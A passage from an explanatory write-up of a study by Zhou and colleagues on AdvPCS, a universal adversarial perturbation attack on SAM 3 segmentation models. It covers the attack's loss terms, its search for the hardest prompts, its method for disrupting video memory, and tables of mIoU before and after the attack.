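where $\tau$ is a negative target value. The weight $w_j$ is 1 for text and points and a separate setting $\lambda$ for boxes, which can give them more influence because they proved hardest to attack. A further term keeps the detector's probabilities similar across the three kinds of prompt, so that the perturbation does not specialise in one of them.

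The loss has no equivalent of the maximum in Attack-SAM's loss, so it pulls scores that are already below $\tau$ back up. This matters less if $\tau$ is very low, because few scores would fall below it.

AdvPCS also looks for the prompts that are hardest to attack. A language model rewrites the noun phrase in several ways, and the attack tries points on the left, centre and right of the object and boxes enlarged by 15% and 30%. It then optimises the perturbation against the prompts with the highest detector scores. This resembles adversarial training, except that the attacker trains the perturbation on the worst cases instead of the defender training the model on them.

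For video, the attack compares how the tracker's memory changes from one frame to the next with and without the perturbation. It aims to make the perturbed memory change in the opposite direction from the clean memory by reducing the cosine similarity between the two changes. It does this for both the memory features and the object pointer, a compact description of the tracked object. Because cosine similarity ignores length, a tiny change in the wrong direction counts as much as a large one.

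Zhou and colleagues computed the perturbations only on SA-CO, a dataset released with SAM 3. The table gives the video mIoU of SAM 3 and two variants before and after the attack. DAVIS is a standard video segmentation dataset.

| Prompt and test videos | SAM 3 | SAM 3.1 | E-SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, SA-CO | 68.48%, then 0.00% | 68.73%, then 1.32% | 73.52%, then 12.50% |
| Point, DAVIS | 69.73%, then 7.89% | 81.59%, then 39.13% | 51.55%, then 30.69% |
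| Box, YouTube | 88.28%, then 39.62% | 87.86%, then 52.93% | 57.51%, then 19.25% |

The attack almost completely disables SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 with text prompts, but both models keep a large part of their mIoU with box prompts, so the perturbation is universal only in a limited sense. Some of the difference may be due to the test videos, because the text results come from the dataset used to compute the perturbations, while the other rows use different datasets.

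The video results are not consistently better or worse than those on single images. With box prompts on the YouTube data, SAM 3 kept 39.62% on video but only 4.18% on images, and SAM 3.1 kept 52.93% on video and 12.61% on images. E-SAM3 showed the reverse, keeping 19.25% on video and 59.43% on images. The SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 results would fit the idea that tracking helps a model recover from an attack, but memory alone cannot explain the pattern across all three models.
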